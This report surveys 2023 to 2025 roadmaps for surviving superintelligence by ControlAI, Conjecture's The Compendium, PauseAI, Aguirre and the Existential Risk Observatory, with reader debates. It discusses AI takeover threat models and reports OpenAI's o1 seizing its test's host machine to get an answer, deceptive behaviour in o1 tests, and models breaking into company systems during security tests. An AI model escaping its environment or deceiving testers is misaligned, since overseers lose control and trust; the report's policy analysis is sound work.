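# Roadmaps for surviving superintelligence by pessimist groups other than MIRI, 2023 to 2025

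## The groups, their documents and the terms they use

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans in general ability, not only at single tasks such as chess. Several leading AI companies have said they want to build it. Some researchers and campaigners think that if anyone builds it with present methods, humanity will probably die out or permanently lose control of its future. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups of them published survival roadmaps, which are plans for what governments and companies must do, and in what order, for humanity to survive superintelligence.

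In May 2023, before the roadmaps appeared, hundreds of scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories did not say what anyone should do about it. Governments were already working on AI by then, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, trace to the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. They also report a common complaint among researchers that most of the resulting initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or loose principles.

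Miotti wrote *Taking control* for the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government called for November 2023. He rated the summit's possible outcomes in advance, calling voluntary measures "insufficient" and reserving "excellent" for concrete limits on the growth of AI systems. He also thought the opportunity to act was temporary, because it existed only while few companies could build the most advanced systems and the hardware was expensive and concentrated in few places.

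Several authors also believed that nobody else had written a comprehensive plan. *A Narrow Path* said in 2024 that its team had found no other. Later, according to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of both houses of the US Congress asked what legislation would help.

### The groups and how they overlap

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, an AI company in London, in March 2022. Leahy and Black had earlier started EleutherAI, an open-source community that released some of the largest open language models of the time. Conjecture's *Our Story* compares the company's approach to that of the Wright brothers, who worked out how to control a glider before they worked on the engine. Leahy announced in March 2026 that the project was ending.

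Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit with separate legal entities in Britain and the United States. According to its *About Us* page, its staff draft bills, make videos and lobby politicians. The group now calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

PauseAI is an activist movement that anyone can join. It wants a worldwide pause on training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit in the Netherlands directed by Otto Barten, tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems beyond GPT-4 for at least six months. His roadmap is an essay published under his name alone.

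The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is the oldest of these organisations. Its staff write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that it was founded in 2000 and began with technical research on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. From mid-2023 it shifted its effort towards policy and public communication.

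These six opinions are not independent. Miotti co-wrote the three 2023 papers as well as *A Narrow Path* and *The Compendium*, and *Taking control* lists him as affiliated with both ControlAI and Conjecture. *The Compendium* has five authors, including Leahy, Alfour and Adam Shimi, a policy researcher at ControlAI. Leahy advised ControlAI before he became its US director in 2026. Tolga Bilge, another ControlAI researcher, co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, proposed a separate treaty and commented on the Observatory's paper. In Time, Barten named Leahy, Miotti and the physicist Max Tegmark as people thinking along similar lines.

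*The Compendium* and *A Narrow Path* come largely from the same circle of people, so agreement between them is weak corroboration. Agreement between that circle and PauseAI, Aguirre or MIRI is somewhat stronger corroboration because, judging by the bylines, they wrote separately.

### The documents in order

The roadmaps other than MIRI's appeared over about seventeen months:

- October 2023: Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis published *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a paper proposing a single international institution for advanced AI research.
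- October 2023: Miotti and Akash Wasil published *Taking control*, a policy paper with three recommendations to governments. (One copy has Miotti's name alone and a date in 2025, but the text is about the 2023 summit.)
- November 2023: Miotti and Wasil followed it with *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.
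- October 2024: Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport published *A Narrow Path*, a long policy plan for lawmakers in three phases, which they call safety, stability and flourishing.
- October 2024: PauseAI (2024) posted the current version of its proposal, a web page of short demands that a reader can finish in a few minutes.
- October 2024: Leahy and colleagues published *The Compendium*, a website for readers with no technical background, which they call a "living document" and promise to revise.
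- November 2024: Barten proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in a magazine article of about a thousand words.
- March 2025: Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, made his case in an essay of some sixty pages, with technical appendixes.
- March 2025: Scholefield and colleagues turned the Observatory's idea into a research paper, mostly a review of other people's treaty proposals, with their own at the end.

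Because the documents differ in form, they can't fairly be expected to give the same level of detail. PauseAI's page has a line or two on matters that fill a chapter of *A Narrow Path*, so a gap in it may mean only that the page is short. *The Compendium* mainly argues that the race to build superhuman AI must stop, and gives less detail on how to stop it.

In 2023 Miotti wanted an international laboratory to continue advanced research under guard, with everyone else barred from it. He has since written that a globally enforced ban must come before any plan for a "safe" superintelligence, and that ControlAI is unsure whether such a plan should ever follow.

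### MIRI's position

MIRI's case reached a wide public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the advance towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The coalition would cap the computing used to train AI, restrict some research and track specialised AI chips. Scher and colleagues regard a halt as the only acceptable answer to the risk of AI systems taking over. They admit that it would mean losing benefits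 from AI, adding some risk of authoritarian abuse and giving up the American lead, and that the political will for it does not exist today. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty, so readers need not share MIRI's pessimism to support it.

Every document listed above came out at least eight months before MIRI's draft treaty, so where Barten or Aguirre asks for less than MIRI does, he is not rejecting that treaty. AI methods also improve over time, so a given amount of computing could produce a more capable system in late 2025 than in late 2023. A cap on computing written in late 2025 was therefore less strict than an identical one written two years earlier.

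### Who counts as a pessimist

In this report, a pessimist is someone who thinks AI development will probably end in disaster if it continues on its present course, and that survival would take a deliberate change of direction. Many people who worry about AI don't fit this definition. Dario Amodei, for example, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, but he runs the AI company Anthropic and builds the technology anyway. MIRI's staff do fit it. They write in their *Summary* of the draft agreement that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Leahy and colleagues agree, and expect humans to be powerless before systems that are indifferent to them. ControlAI also agrees. PauseAI belongs with these groups on policy, though its proposal is a list of demands and contains no forecast.

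Aguirre is less gloomy. He thinks that superhuman general AI would be inherently uncontrollable and would end the human era, but he leaves open how such an AI would treat people ("Perhaps it would treat us well, perhaps not"). Much of his essay describes what people should build instead, which is powerful systems that stay under human control. He calls these Tool AI. He allows that humanity may one day choose to build something more independent, once it has the science and the institutions to do so safely. He still wants to stop the development of human-level AI as well as superhuman AI.

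The Observatory's position is further from those of the other groups. Barten wrote in November 2024 that existing AI was far below the level at which humans might lose control. His treaty would therefore commit signatories to halt unsafe training only once public safety institutes judged that AI had come too close to that level. Even then, a company could continue training if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was tiny. He suggests a limit of 0.002% a year, the figure he gives for nuclear reactors. A committed pessimist would doubt that anyone could show this, or that the institutes would see the danger in time.

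### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, but these writers define it differently. Aguirre uses the term only for systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans. Leahy and colleagues set the practical threshold at an AI that can do every task a human can do on a computer. Scher and colleagues mean AI with human-level performance across all cognitive domains. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty paper lists AGI and superintelligence as names for the same kind of technology.

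These disagreements would matter more if the authors thought AGI was a safe place to stop. Most don't, because an AI that can do everything a human researcher can do can also do AI research, and it may then improve AI much faster than people could. Scher and colleagues think this loop could lead to substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. Their agreement is nominally about superintelligence, but they aim to stop progress before any AGI that could automate AI research. A "ban on superintelligence" may therefore start at a lower level of capability than its title suggests.

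A halt is a binding stop to the development of more capable general AI, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions, called exit conditions, are met. PauseAI, Miotti, Barten and MIRI would all exempt narrow systems, such as those that detect cancer in medical images.

Most of the authors would enforce limits through computing hardware. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers over and over, and the arithmetic this takes can be counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of hardware. A slow cluster of chips that runs for a year can do as much arithmetic as a fast one that runs for a week. A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing that anyone may use to train or run an AI system. MIRI's drafters measure hardware capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the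 same capacity. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

Scholefield and colleagues explain that a compute cap is appealing because more training computing tends to produce more capable systems, and because chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, which makes them easier to trace than ideas. The cap's weakness is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same ability with less computing, so a fixed cap permits increasingly capable systems over time.

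Verification, a term from treaties, is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. A safety case, a term from safety regulation, is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe, which a regulator must accept before the work goes ahead. Miotti wants developers to carry the burden of showing safety because, under the companies' voluntary policies of 2023, auditors had to show that a system was dangerous before anyone stopped it.

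A necessary condition must hold for something to happen, and a sufficient condition guarantees that it will. Fuel is necessary for a petrol car to run, but it isn't sufficient, because the battery may be dead. The roadmaps contain claims of both kinds, sometimes within a page of each other. When Miotti calls a worldwide ban the precondition for any safe superintelligence, he is claiming that the ban is necessary and leaving open what else humanity will need. When Scher and colleagues call their proposal "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI", they are claiming that it would prevent superintelligence for a time if governments adopted it today, not that it would let humanity survive superintelligence for ever.

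To refute the claim that a halt is necessary, a critic has to find another route to survival. Barten in effect offers one when he argues that governments can wait until the danger is near. The claim that a halt is sufficient fails if superintelligence could arrive in spite of it, for example through a secret project or a method that needs far fewer chips. The same distinction applies to alignment, which many researchers treat as the problem to solve. Barten and Aguirre both reply that solving it would not be enough, Barten because one friendly AI does not stop someone else from building an unfriendly one.

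## The Compendium's argument that survival requires stopping the race

Leahy and colleagues wrote *The Compendium* to persuade readers that a halt is necessary. Most of its arguments were already in circulation, but Leahy said in a November 2024 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, that they were scattered across blog posts and interviews, often in needlessly technical language. He also thought that many people who talk about AI risk avoid its politics because they have conflicts of interest.

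The argument therefore depends on both a technical claim and a political one. A race to build superhuman AI would be much less frightening if engineers knew how to control it, and without a race, researchers could take as long as they liked to learn how.

### Why the authors expect people to lose control

People write the instructions in an ordinary program, so when it misbehaves a programmer can look for the faulty line. In a modern AI system, an automatic procedure sets billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them what the system will do in a new situation. Leahy summarizes this by saying that AI is grown, not written. His company, Conjecture, drew the same contrast in its roadmap for 2025, *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, and proposed building AI more the way engineers build other software.

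This ignorance becomes dangerous when the thing people are growing may be very capable and they can't tell in advance how capable it will be. Farmers bred cattle for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, but cattle were never capable enough to take over.

Leahy and colleagues think this is the situation with AI because humanity has no formal theory of intelligence. An engineer can calculate the load at which a bridge will fail, but nobody can calculate from an AI system's design what it will be able to do. They dismiss most of the debate about whether AGI is possible as pseudoscience and rely instead on the trend, in which AI keeps passing human benchmarks and progress depends more on resources than on new insights. They expect progress to speed up once AI can do AI research, and think an AI about as smart as humanity could pass every human scientific frontier within weeks or months.

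Without a theory, The Compendium also can't prove that the trend will last. It names electricity as the most likely obstacle and compares the yearly consumption of AI data centres to that of 1,000 average American households. A reader who replied to the online announcement calculated that a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws as much power as about 121,000 households, and the writers promised to check. If the reader was right, electricity is a bigger obstacle than The Compendium implied, though companies were already building clusters of that size.

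The Compendium then considers what an AI far more capable than people could do to them. It argues that, as a general rule, powerful entities control weaker ones, and the weak can fight back only if the strong are not actually that strong. It illustrates this with chess, giving an average player, rated 1200, a one-in-a-million chance against a grandmaster rated 2500 and essentially no chance against the best program, rated 3600.

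The first of those figures is too low. In the Elo rating system, a player who trails by *d* points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where a draw counts as half a point. The amateur's expected score is about 1 in 1,800 against the grandmaster and 1 in a million against the program, so the amateur still loses in both cases. But chess favors the stronger side unusually heavily, because both players see the whole board and the rules never change. One critic of the document replied that much of the real world is chaotic, so tiny measurement errors can make even a superb predictor wrong.

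Leahy and colleagues argue that AI could cause human extinction by comparing it to humans' effect on other species. Humans have driven many animals extinct, mostly without wishing them harm, and they expect a vastly superior AI to reshape the world with the same indifference. The notes to a podcast episode with Leahy and Alfour, also titled *The Compendium* (2025), use the phrase "intelligence domination" for this.

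Another reader pointed out that the comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. As people became more knowledgeable, they began to value animals, set up nature reserves and even tried to bring back the mammoth. That reply is fair but offers limited comfort, because the reserves came after many extinctions and the animals had no say in them.

### Whether the strong always control the weak

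The sharpest dispute in the replies was about the general rule. A critic observed that nothing physical stops the American armed forces from overthrowing the civilian government, yet they don't. The critic argued that governments also have fewer tools for shaping generals than developers have for shaping AI, since nobody can read or edit a general's mind. The critic added that a small person can drive a giant dump truck, and saw no reason why a powerful AI must be beyond human control.

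Someone answered that "the military" is not a single agent. A coup requires coordination, and if a general ordered troops to storm the Capitol, his subordinates would probably report him to military police. On this view, the civilian government survives because the people who hold the weapons check one another, not because the weak have learned to control a united and stronger opponent.

An obvious objection to that answer is that, if coordination is what makes coups hard, a billion copies of some future model would also struggle to organise, avoid detection and hold on to power afterwards. On this view, people who talk about "the AI" launching a coup treat many agents as one.

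Defenders of the pessimist view had two replies. The first was that copies of a model share the same weights, so their values would be very similar, and developers can make the same change to millions of them at once. The second was that the main fear is a single system that improves itself until it needs no allies.

The critic of the coup story then conceded that AI systems will probably end up with most of the world's wealth and power, but expected this to happen gradually and lawfully. The critic suggested that people might enhance their minds to keep up, and might keep their standing because the AIs would inherit human laws, whereas humans inherited no laws from stray cats. A sceptic replied that AIs could run an orderly society among themselves and still have no reason to respect human rights, unless they cared about people more than people care about strays. Another commenter argued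 that human property is safe partly because owners and workers gain from each other, and that if human labour became worthless, AIs or their owners would gain more from taking people's land than from trading with them.

This exchange weakens the rule as The Compendium states it, because power depends on organisation as well as strength. It does less damage to the conclusion, because the critic's peaceful scenario still ends with humans depending on the goodwill of more powerful beings, which is a slower way of losing control. The rule does not establish whether that would also mean extinction.

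### Alignment as a problem for every science

People could live alongside a stronger AI if its goals matched theirs. Leahy and colleagues think achieving this would take billions or trillions of dollars and breakthroughs worthy of Nobel prizes, and suspect there isn't enough time.

The estimate is so high partly because The Compendium defines alignment broadly. Before anyone can steer an AI towards a group's goals, the group has to know what those goals are. Cultures and countries disagree about immigration, the role of the state and morality in general, and The Compendium finds little scientific progress on reconciling their views. People would also have to foresee the consequences of pursuing their goals, which requires better science in every technical field. The Compendium argues that even a complete account of what happens inside a language model would not be enough, just as a complete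 neuroscience would not explain how a company works.

A sympathetic but doubtful reader proposed that developers align AI to a constitution with procedures for settling conflicts and amending itself, so that nobody would need to resolve every disagreement about values in advance. Democracies work roughly this way. The proposal would considerably shrink the political part of the problem, but developers would still have to make a very capable system follow the constitution when nobody can check whether it does.

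The Compendium likens present safety methods to whack-a-mole, because developers train a system to stop displaying a bad behaviour without fixing whatever produced it. When a reader asked for evidence, a researcher cited three recent papers, including one of their own, on chatbots turned into agents, which act through tools such as a web browser. The chatbots' safety training carried over poorly. A model might refuse to explain how to do something harmful, then do it when given the tools. The reader replied that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 had refused in 85% of cases and that models which reasoned more did better, so perhaps the weaker ones hadn't understood the consequences. The evidence shows that safety training in 2024 had gaps, but not that the method can never work, which is closer to what the Compendium's argument needs.

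Some researchers hope that AI will do the alignment research, but *The Compendium* argues that people would still have to check the results, which it compares to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to MIRI's 2025 book, similarly argues that people can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right.

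One commenter preferred a scheme in which smart scientists review somewhat smarter ones, who must show all their work and pass tests in a wide range of extreme situations. The disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. The scheme might work if each generation of AI is only a little better than its reviewers. But The Compendium predicts that AI will surpass human science within weeks, which would soon leave the reviewers unable to judge its work.

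Several readers thought the weakest step came earlier, in explaining why an AI would care so little about people. One called the picture outdated because it comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a machine that ruthlessly maximises a badly chosen objective, whereas today's models behave more like humans and grasp the nuances of an instruction. Others conceded that language models have strong habits of following norms, and called this a real but incomplete help. Another reader worried that these models learn to play characters from their training text, including villains, and that a clever prompt may bring back a villain that developers have trained them not to play.

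The Compendium argues that the danger comes from AI's power and autonomy and does not require hostile intent. It says that as systems become more capable and act more independently, they will pursue goals that diverge from human ones. That prediction needs an argument. When one reader said that the document contained no detailed case for extinction, an author acknowledged that others, especially technical readers, had made the same complaint, and said that the team was working on it.

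A more modest version of the argument would be easier to defend. Developers grow these systems without understanding them, so nobody can currently rule out that a superhuman one would be indifferent to people. Anyone who accepts this and thinks the chance is more than tiny has a strong reason to favor a halt. But the case for a halt would then depend on how much risk a person will tolerate, rather than on The Compendium's claim that disaster would certainly follow.

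### Why the companies keep going

Leahy and colleagues believe that ideology drives the race. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that nobody can understand it in purely economic terms, and sorted the people behind it into five overlapping groups:

- Utopists think they must build AGI first in order to bring about a good future. He puts Anthropic and many people at OpenAI here.
- Big Tech companies want power, whether or not they believe in utopia.
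- Accelerationists hold that technology is always good, so that anyone who opposes building it is in the wrong.
- Zealots, a small group, would welcome AI's replacing humanity.
- Opportunists follow the money, and were in blockchain before.

Leahy says small companies run by utopists started the race. Google then backed DeepMind, Microsoft backed OpenAI and Amazon backed Anthropic, and large corporations now supply most of the resources.

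Leahy describes the result as a trap. Each company reasons that if it stops, a less careful one will win, and he accepts that racing may be rational for such a company. People who think AGI is too dangerous to build tend to leave, so those who remain are the least worried. He compares their reassurances to an oil executive's opinion on climate change. He says a company head who really wanted to stop would go to the president, the United Nations and the newspapers and beg them to stop everybody at once.

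The Buddhism and AI Initiative's *Timeline of the AGI Movement* (2026) gives some support to the claim about ideology. It draws on three sources and reports that they agree on the broad history: *The Compendium*, an independent researcher's archive, and a critical paper that treats AGI largely as a fantasy serving capitalist ends. In the 1990s, small circles of enthusiasts discussed the coming of superhuman machines on mailing lists. Shane Legg, who took part in a list Yudkowsky had started, co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and the company found early investors through Yudkowsky's network. MIRI and DeepMind, the first company devoted to general AI, thus both came out of these circles.

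A movement can be sustained by something other than what started it. If Big Tech is absorbing the utopists, as Leahy says, then profit and power explain a growing share of the race, and governments have a lot of experience regulating companies that want profit. His trap would still hold despite this objection, since it applies to companies whatever their motives. The Compendium's claim about ideology matters more for persuasion, because someone who expects to bring about utopia is harder to sway with fines.

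The Compendium also accuses many safety efforts of serving the companies in the race. One of its examples is a passage in which Anthropic said it generally did not publish a certain kind of work, to avoid speeding up AI progress, although it later released its Claude models. A commenter supplied the rest of the passage, which said that Anthropic had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and released it only once the gap with other public systems had narrowed. Readers may still think the release was a mistake, but the shortened quotation makes the contradiction look plainer than it was.

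### What must hold for humanity to survive

Leahy and colleagues conclude that to survive, humanity must oppose both the race and the ideology behind it, and must build global governance "mature enough to develop technology conscientiously and justly". They say the world is far from this but could achieve it. Their premises imply several more specific conditions.

The Compendium argues that the stop has to come before AGI, which could automate further AI research. It has to bind everyone, because if one company withdraws alone, others can continue. It also has to last until people can align superhuman AI, a task that The Compendium defines broadly to include values and institutions as well as engineering. Leahy opposes any private company building AGI in the foreseeable future. He thinks humanity should decide democratically whether to build it at all, and says he should get a vote like anybody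 else.

These are necessary conditions, and "mature" is the vaguest of them. The summary gives no test for whether a government's institutions have matured enough, so people could declare the condition met, or deny it indefinitely, depending on whether they want development to resume.

### The case against waiting for evidence

Much of the AI policy of 2023 and 2024 followed an if-then pattern, in which a company or government names a dangerous ability in advance, tests new models for it, and tightens the rules when a model shows it. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, for example, sets out safety levels and the protections that the company must have in place when a model reaches each one. *The Compendium* calls this approach the "reactive framework" and argues that it will fail.

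The Compendium's main argument against relying on thresholds is that people dispute a threshold just when a system crosses it. It cites the "AI effect", the long-standing habit of deciding that whatever a machine has just learned to do was never real intelligence. A test result that looks decisive on paper may therefore lead to an argument about the test. The Compendium also doubts that a "warning shot", a frightening but survivable incident, would bring governments together. It objects that waiting for harm reverses the burden of proof that the law usually places on dangerous industries. It also objects that the companies' policies include no plan for government enforcement and let the companies amend their own rules. Leahy compares the repeated calls for more evaluations to the tobacco industry's calls for more research on lung cancer, which gave the industry time.

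One reader replied that policies like Anthropic's are proactive because they define each level before any model reaches it and require protections once one does, without waiting for harm. This answers the charge about harm but not the one about disputed thresholds, because someone still has to decide that a model has reached a level, and under a voluntary policy that person works for the company. The same reader defended amendments by arguing that a company should learn what works before a government writes the rules into law, but acknowledged that this argument depends on the company being reasonable.

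The thread also contained a small example of a disputed threshold. The authors had mentioned reports that OpenAI's o1 model behaved deceptively in tests, and complained that people were questioning those reports. A reader objected that the testers had induced the deception to measure what the model *could* do, so the results were little evidence of whether it would deceive anyone on its own. The authors agreed to go back to the evidence. This exchange supports their prediction that people will argue over test results. But it also suggests that the objections may be valid, and a government that treated every objection as stalling would sometimes act on bad evidence.

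Another objection, from a commenter, was that the AI effect might have been a persuasive worry before ChatGPT, but by late 2024 the American government had issued a national security memorandum on AI and was taking its abilities almost seriously enough. However, a government that believes AI will be enormously powerful may decide to race rather than halt, and The Compendium predicted that nations would soon back the companies.

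### The step from advice to survival

*The Compendium* ends with advice for readers, mostly about speaking out and organising. One commenter found it odd to tell people that AI risk is the most important issue in the world and that nearly everyone else is approaching it wrongly, and then suggest that they post online and talk to their friends.

One author answered that the team had cut a closing section at the last minute. It was meant to explain how civic action, communication and coordination would add up to preventing extinction, but they hadn't managed to explain this well enough before their deadline for the first version.

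Without that section, the document argues that a halt is necessary but leaves open whether its advice would produce one. A halt would require public concern to move governments, governments to agree with one another, and the agreement to last as long as alignment takes. Any of these could fail. *A Narrow Path* goes much further on the policies a government should adopt, but a list of policies can't show that enough people will demand them.

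### How MIRI's grounds differ

MIRI also wants a halt and agrees with much of the Compendium's technical argument. MIRI's researchers write that the field is on course to build superintelligence with little or no understanding of how the systems work and no robust way to steer them. They think reaching the necessary understanding could take decades.

Motives matter much less in MIRI's version. If present methods lead to catastrophe, a well-meaning company would fail just as a greedy one would, which is why the book's title refers to *anyone*. Leahy also says that good intentions won't save a racing company, but *The Compendium* treats the beliefs of the people in the race as part of the problem. A reader could accept MIRI's case without any opinion about utopists, but accepting all of *The Compendium* also requires accepting its contested account of the companies' politics.

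MIRI's researchers have also tried to win over people who doubt the danger. They argue that humanity should build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand, even before agreeing to use it. The Compendium is more demanding, calling on people to reject the race now and to build institutions fit to govern the technology afterwards.

If a laboratory could prove that its superintelligence would obey it, MIRI's central objection would be much weaker, though MIRI's researchers also worry about misuse and instability between states. Leahy would still object, because a private company would be making a choice that belongs to humanity.

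## ControlAI's safety conditions: which AI systems may not be built

Leahy and colleagues argued for a halt but did not write rules for one. Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport wrote such rules for lawmakers in Phase 0, the opening part of *A Narrow Path*. Phase 0 aims to prevent anyone in the world from building superintelligence for 20 years.

Miotti explained the 20-year figure in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Writing down a number forced the team to check whether they would expect their measures, all in force, to prevent superintelligence for that long. He compared this to working through a proof, rather than having a general feeling that a policy helps. The team thinks that superintelligence could arrive within three to 15 years and that governments are slow. Miotti knows people who consider even 20 years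 too short.

Weaker AI would carry on in the meantime. Miotti expects it to automate most human labour at current rates, so Phase 0 is not a plan for keeping the economy as it is. It rests on four conditions:

- No AI may improve other AIs.
- No AI may be able to break out of the environment in which it runs.
- No AI may be unbounded, meaning that its developer can't say in advance what it will be able to do.
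- General ability must stay below the level at which an AI would be superhuman at tasks of every kind.

The bans on self-improvement and on breaking out mainly keep the other two conditions effective. A limit on an AI's ability does little if the AI can raise its own ability or leave the computer where the limit applies. For this reason, Miotti calls the ban on AIs improving AIs a necessary condition.

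A national regulator in each country would enforce the conditions. It could stop a training run or a whole project, revoke a company's licence permanently, remove teams from their jobs and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases it could dissolve the company and auction its assets. Heavy penalties make sense because a fine means little to people who expect to own the technology that runs the future economy. The scheme relies on the large assumption that neither ministers nor companies could pressure the regulator.

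In an emergency, the developer or the company that rents out the computers would have to shut the model down. One early reader asked why the regulator shouldn't do it instead, since a company that would lose money from a shutdown might hesitate, and it could sue the regulator afterwards if the shutdown was needless. The reader guessed that the arrangement was meant as a stopgap until chips had built-in controls.

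### No AIs improving AIs

Any limit on AI is based on what people know when they write it, so an AI that discovers better training methods could make the limit obsolete. If that AI worked at machine speed, nobody could follow what it was doing. Miotti points out that developers don't understand even their present systems, which people improve at a human pace.

ControlAI's ban on software improving software applies only when a "found system" improves a found system, because a broader ban would outlaw much of computing. ControlAI coined the term for a program that a mathematical optimisation procedure arrives at, as opposed to one that people write. A language model is a found system because a training procedure sets its billions of numbers. People may still improve AI themselves and use handwritten code to optimise other handwritten code.

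The definition handles some cases easily. A compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can run, isn't a found system if programmers wrote it line by line, so it may speed up AI training by any amount. But some compilers now use small trained models to decide how to arrange the instructions. If one of those makes a language model quicker to train, a found system has helped to build another. People don't worry about this case, but the definition, read literally, seems to cover it.

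Old-fashioned chess engines aren't found systems, because programmers wrote their rules for judging a position. Strong modern engines judge positions with a trained network, so they are at least partly found, but an engine that only plays chess improves no other system. DeepMind's AlphaZero, however, learned by playing itself. Each version played the games that trained the next one, very fast and without human teachers. Taken literally, this is a found system improving a found system, and about as clear an example as anyone has built. It is also harmless, because it will only ever play board games. A careful drafter would exempt systems whose abilities the developer can show to be bounded.

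The most important case is a chatbot that helps write the code for training its successor. Miotti's example of what the law should prevent is GPT-4 "considerably" helping with the development of GPT-5. A company could still use AI to transcribe a meeting of its AI developers. It could also use AI to design chips, because a chip is not a found system, although better chips make the next model cheaper to train. When asked about an OpenAI researcher who improves OpenAI's systems with code generated by a language model, Miotti said that this kind of help lies on a spectrum. He said companies should have procedures against full self-improvement and teach their staff how dangerous it is, and that courts would settle borderline cases.

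Much therefore depends on how "considerably" is interpreted. A reader of the announcement had already complained that the condition was not worth including. The reader thought it would block few dangers that the other three conditions didn't, and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The reader preferred a less burdensome plan that kept the other three and relied more on reacting to evidence. One author replied that the definition of found systems had made the condition significantly less burdensome, because the ban now covered "only a very small subset of all AI activities" and left most innocuous software alone. The response was that the policy was still fairly onerous, because ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system run on numbers that an optimisation procedure found.

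Nearly all useful AI is found by mathematical optimization rather than written by hand, as the critic said, but the ban covers only the use of such AI to build AI. Somebody who asks ChatGPT to write a cover letter would be unaffected. The ban would fall almost entirely on AI developers, whose work it would severely restrict.

Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying in 2024 that their models made their engineers faster. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published an account of how it uses AI to speed up its AI research. If the help is considerable, OpenAI could not work like this under Phase 0. The practice OpenAI describes is very close to what the condition is meant to stop, although its lawyers might argue that people are still in charge of the research.

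OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post on the new dangers of faster AI progress. In it, he called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

Others have proposed milder rules. In 2024 an international group of scientists suggested a red line under which no AI should be able to improve itself or other AIs without explicit human approval and assistance. OpenAI could plausibly claim to comply as long as its researchers assign the work. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval are unclear. The Institute for Progress would let automated research continue at a deliberate pace. If it passed some threshold, the government would encourage companies to move computing and staff towards applying existing AI or making automated research safer. The institute accepts that AI might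 still improve much faster than it does now, which is the outcome Miotti and his co-authors want to rule out.

A more radical reply is that the danger is smaller than people generally suppose. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the more capable system that resulted, much as people do, so regulators should give more attention to other risks. This argument applies to an AI that decides for itself whether to do the work. But OpenAI has chosen to use AI for its research, so for now the company's wishes matter more than the AI's.

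This condition bans a use of AI rather than an AI system, so a government could impose it without taking any product off the market. OpenAI, for example, could keep selling its models while its researchers went back to writing their own code. Customers would be harder to control, because any of them might ask a chatbot for a training script. Developers could write into a model's rules of behaviour that it must not help with such research. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of MIRI, in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), see no technological hurdle to this. Developers would still have to enforce the rule against users who disguise their purpose, and much of the code for training an AI looks like any other code.

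### No AIs that can break out

Miotti compares the limits on an AI to a prison, whose thick walls hardly matter if the prisoner can open the cell. An AI that can get out of its virtual environment, copy itself elsewhere or rent more computing power can escape whatever limits its developer set.

Phase 0 would prohibit systems with this ability and put the burden of proof on the developer. A company that discovered the ability in its system would have to remove or constrain it. If it couldn't, Miotti says, the system "shouldn't be around". He wants outside inspectors to decide whether a breakout has occurred, because companies are poor judges of their own systems. When the host suggested that companies had every reason to prevent escapes, Miotti replied that in theory everyone has a reason not to go extinct, but that a system with unrestricted access is more useful in the short term.

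His hard case came from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model in September 2024. The testers gave o1 a broken computer security puzzle that could not be solved as intended. The model gained control over the virtual machine that hosted the puzzle, started a new environment there and got the answer that way. It crossed one boundary but never left the server. People disagreed about whether this was a breakout, and either view was reasonable, because o1 used access that the testers had left open and did so to finish the task they had given it.

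By 2026 there were incidents that made the point without a puzzle. Models from Anthropic and other developers had got into real companies' systems during security tests, as Anthropic described that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

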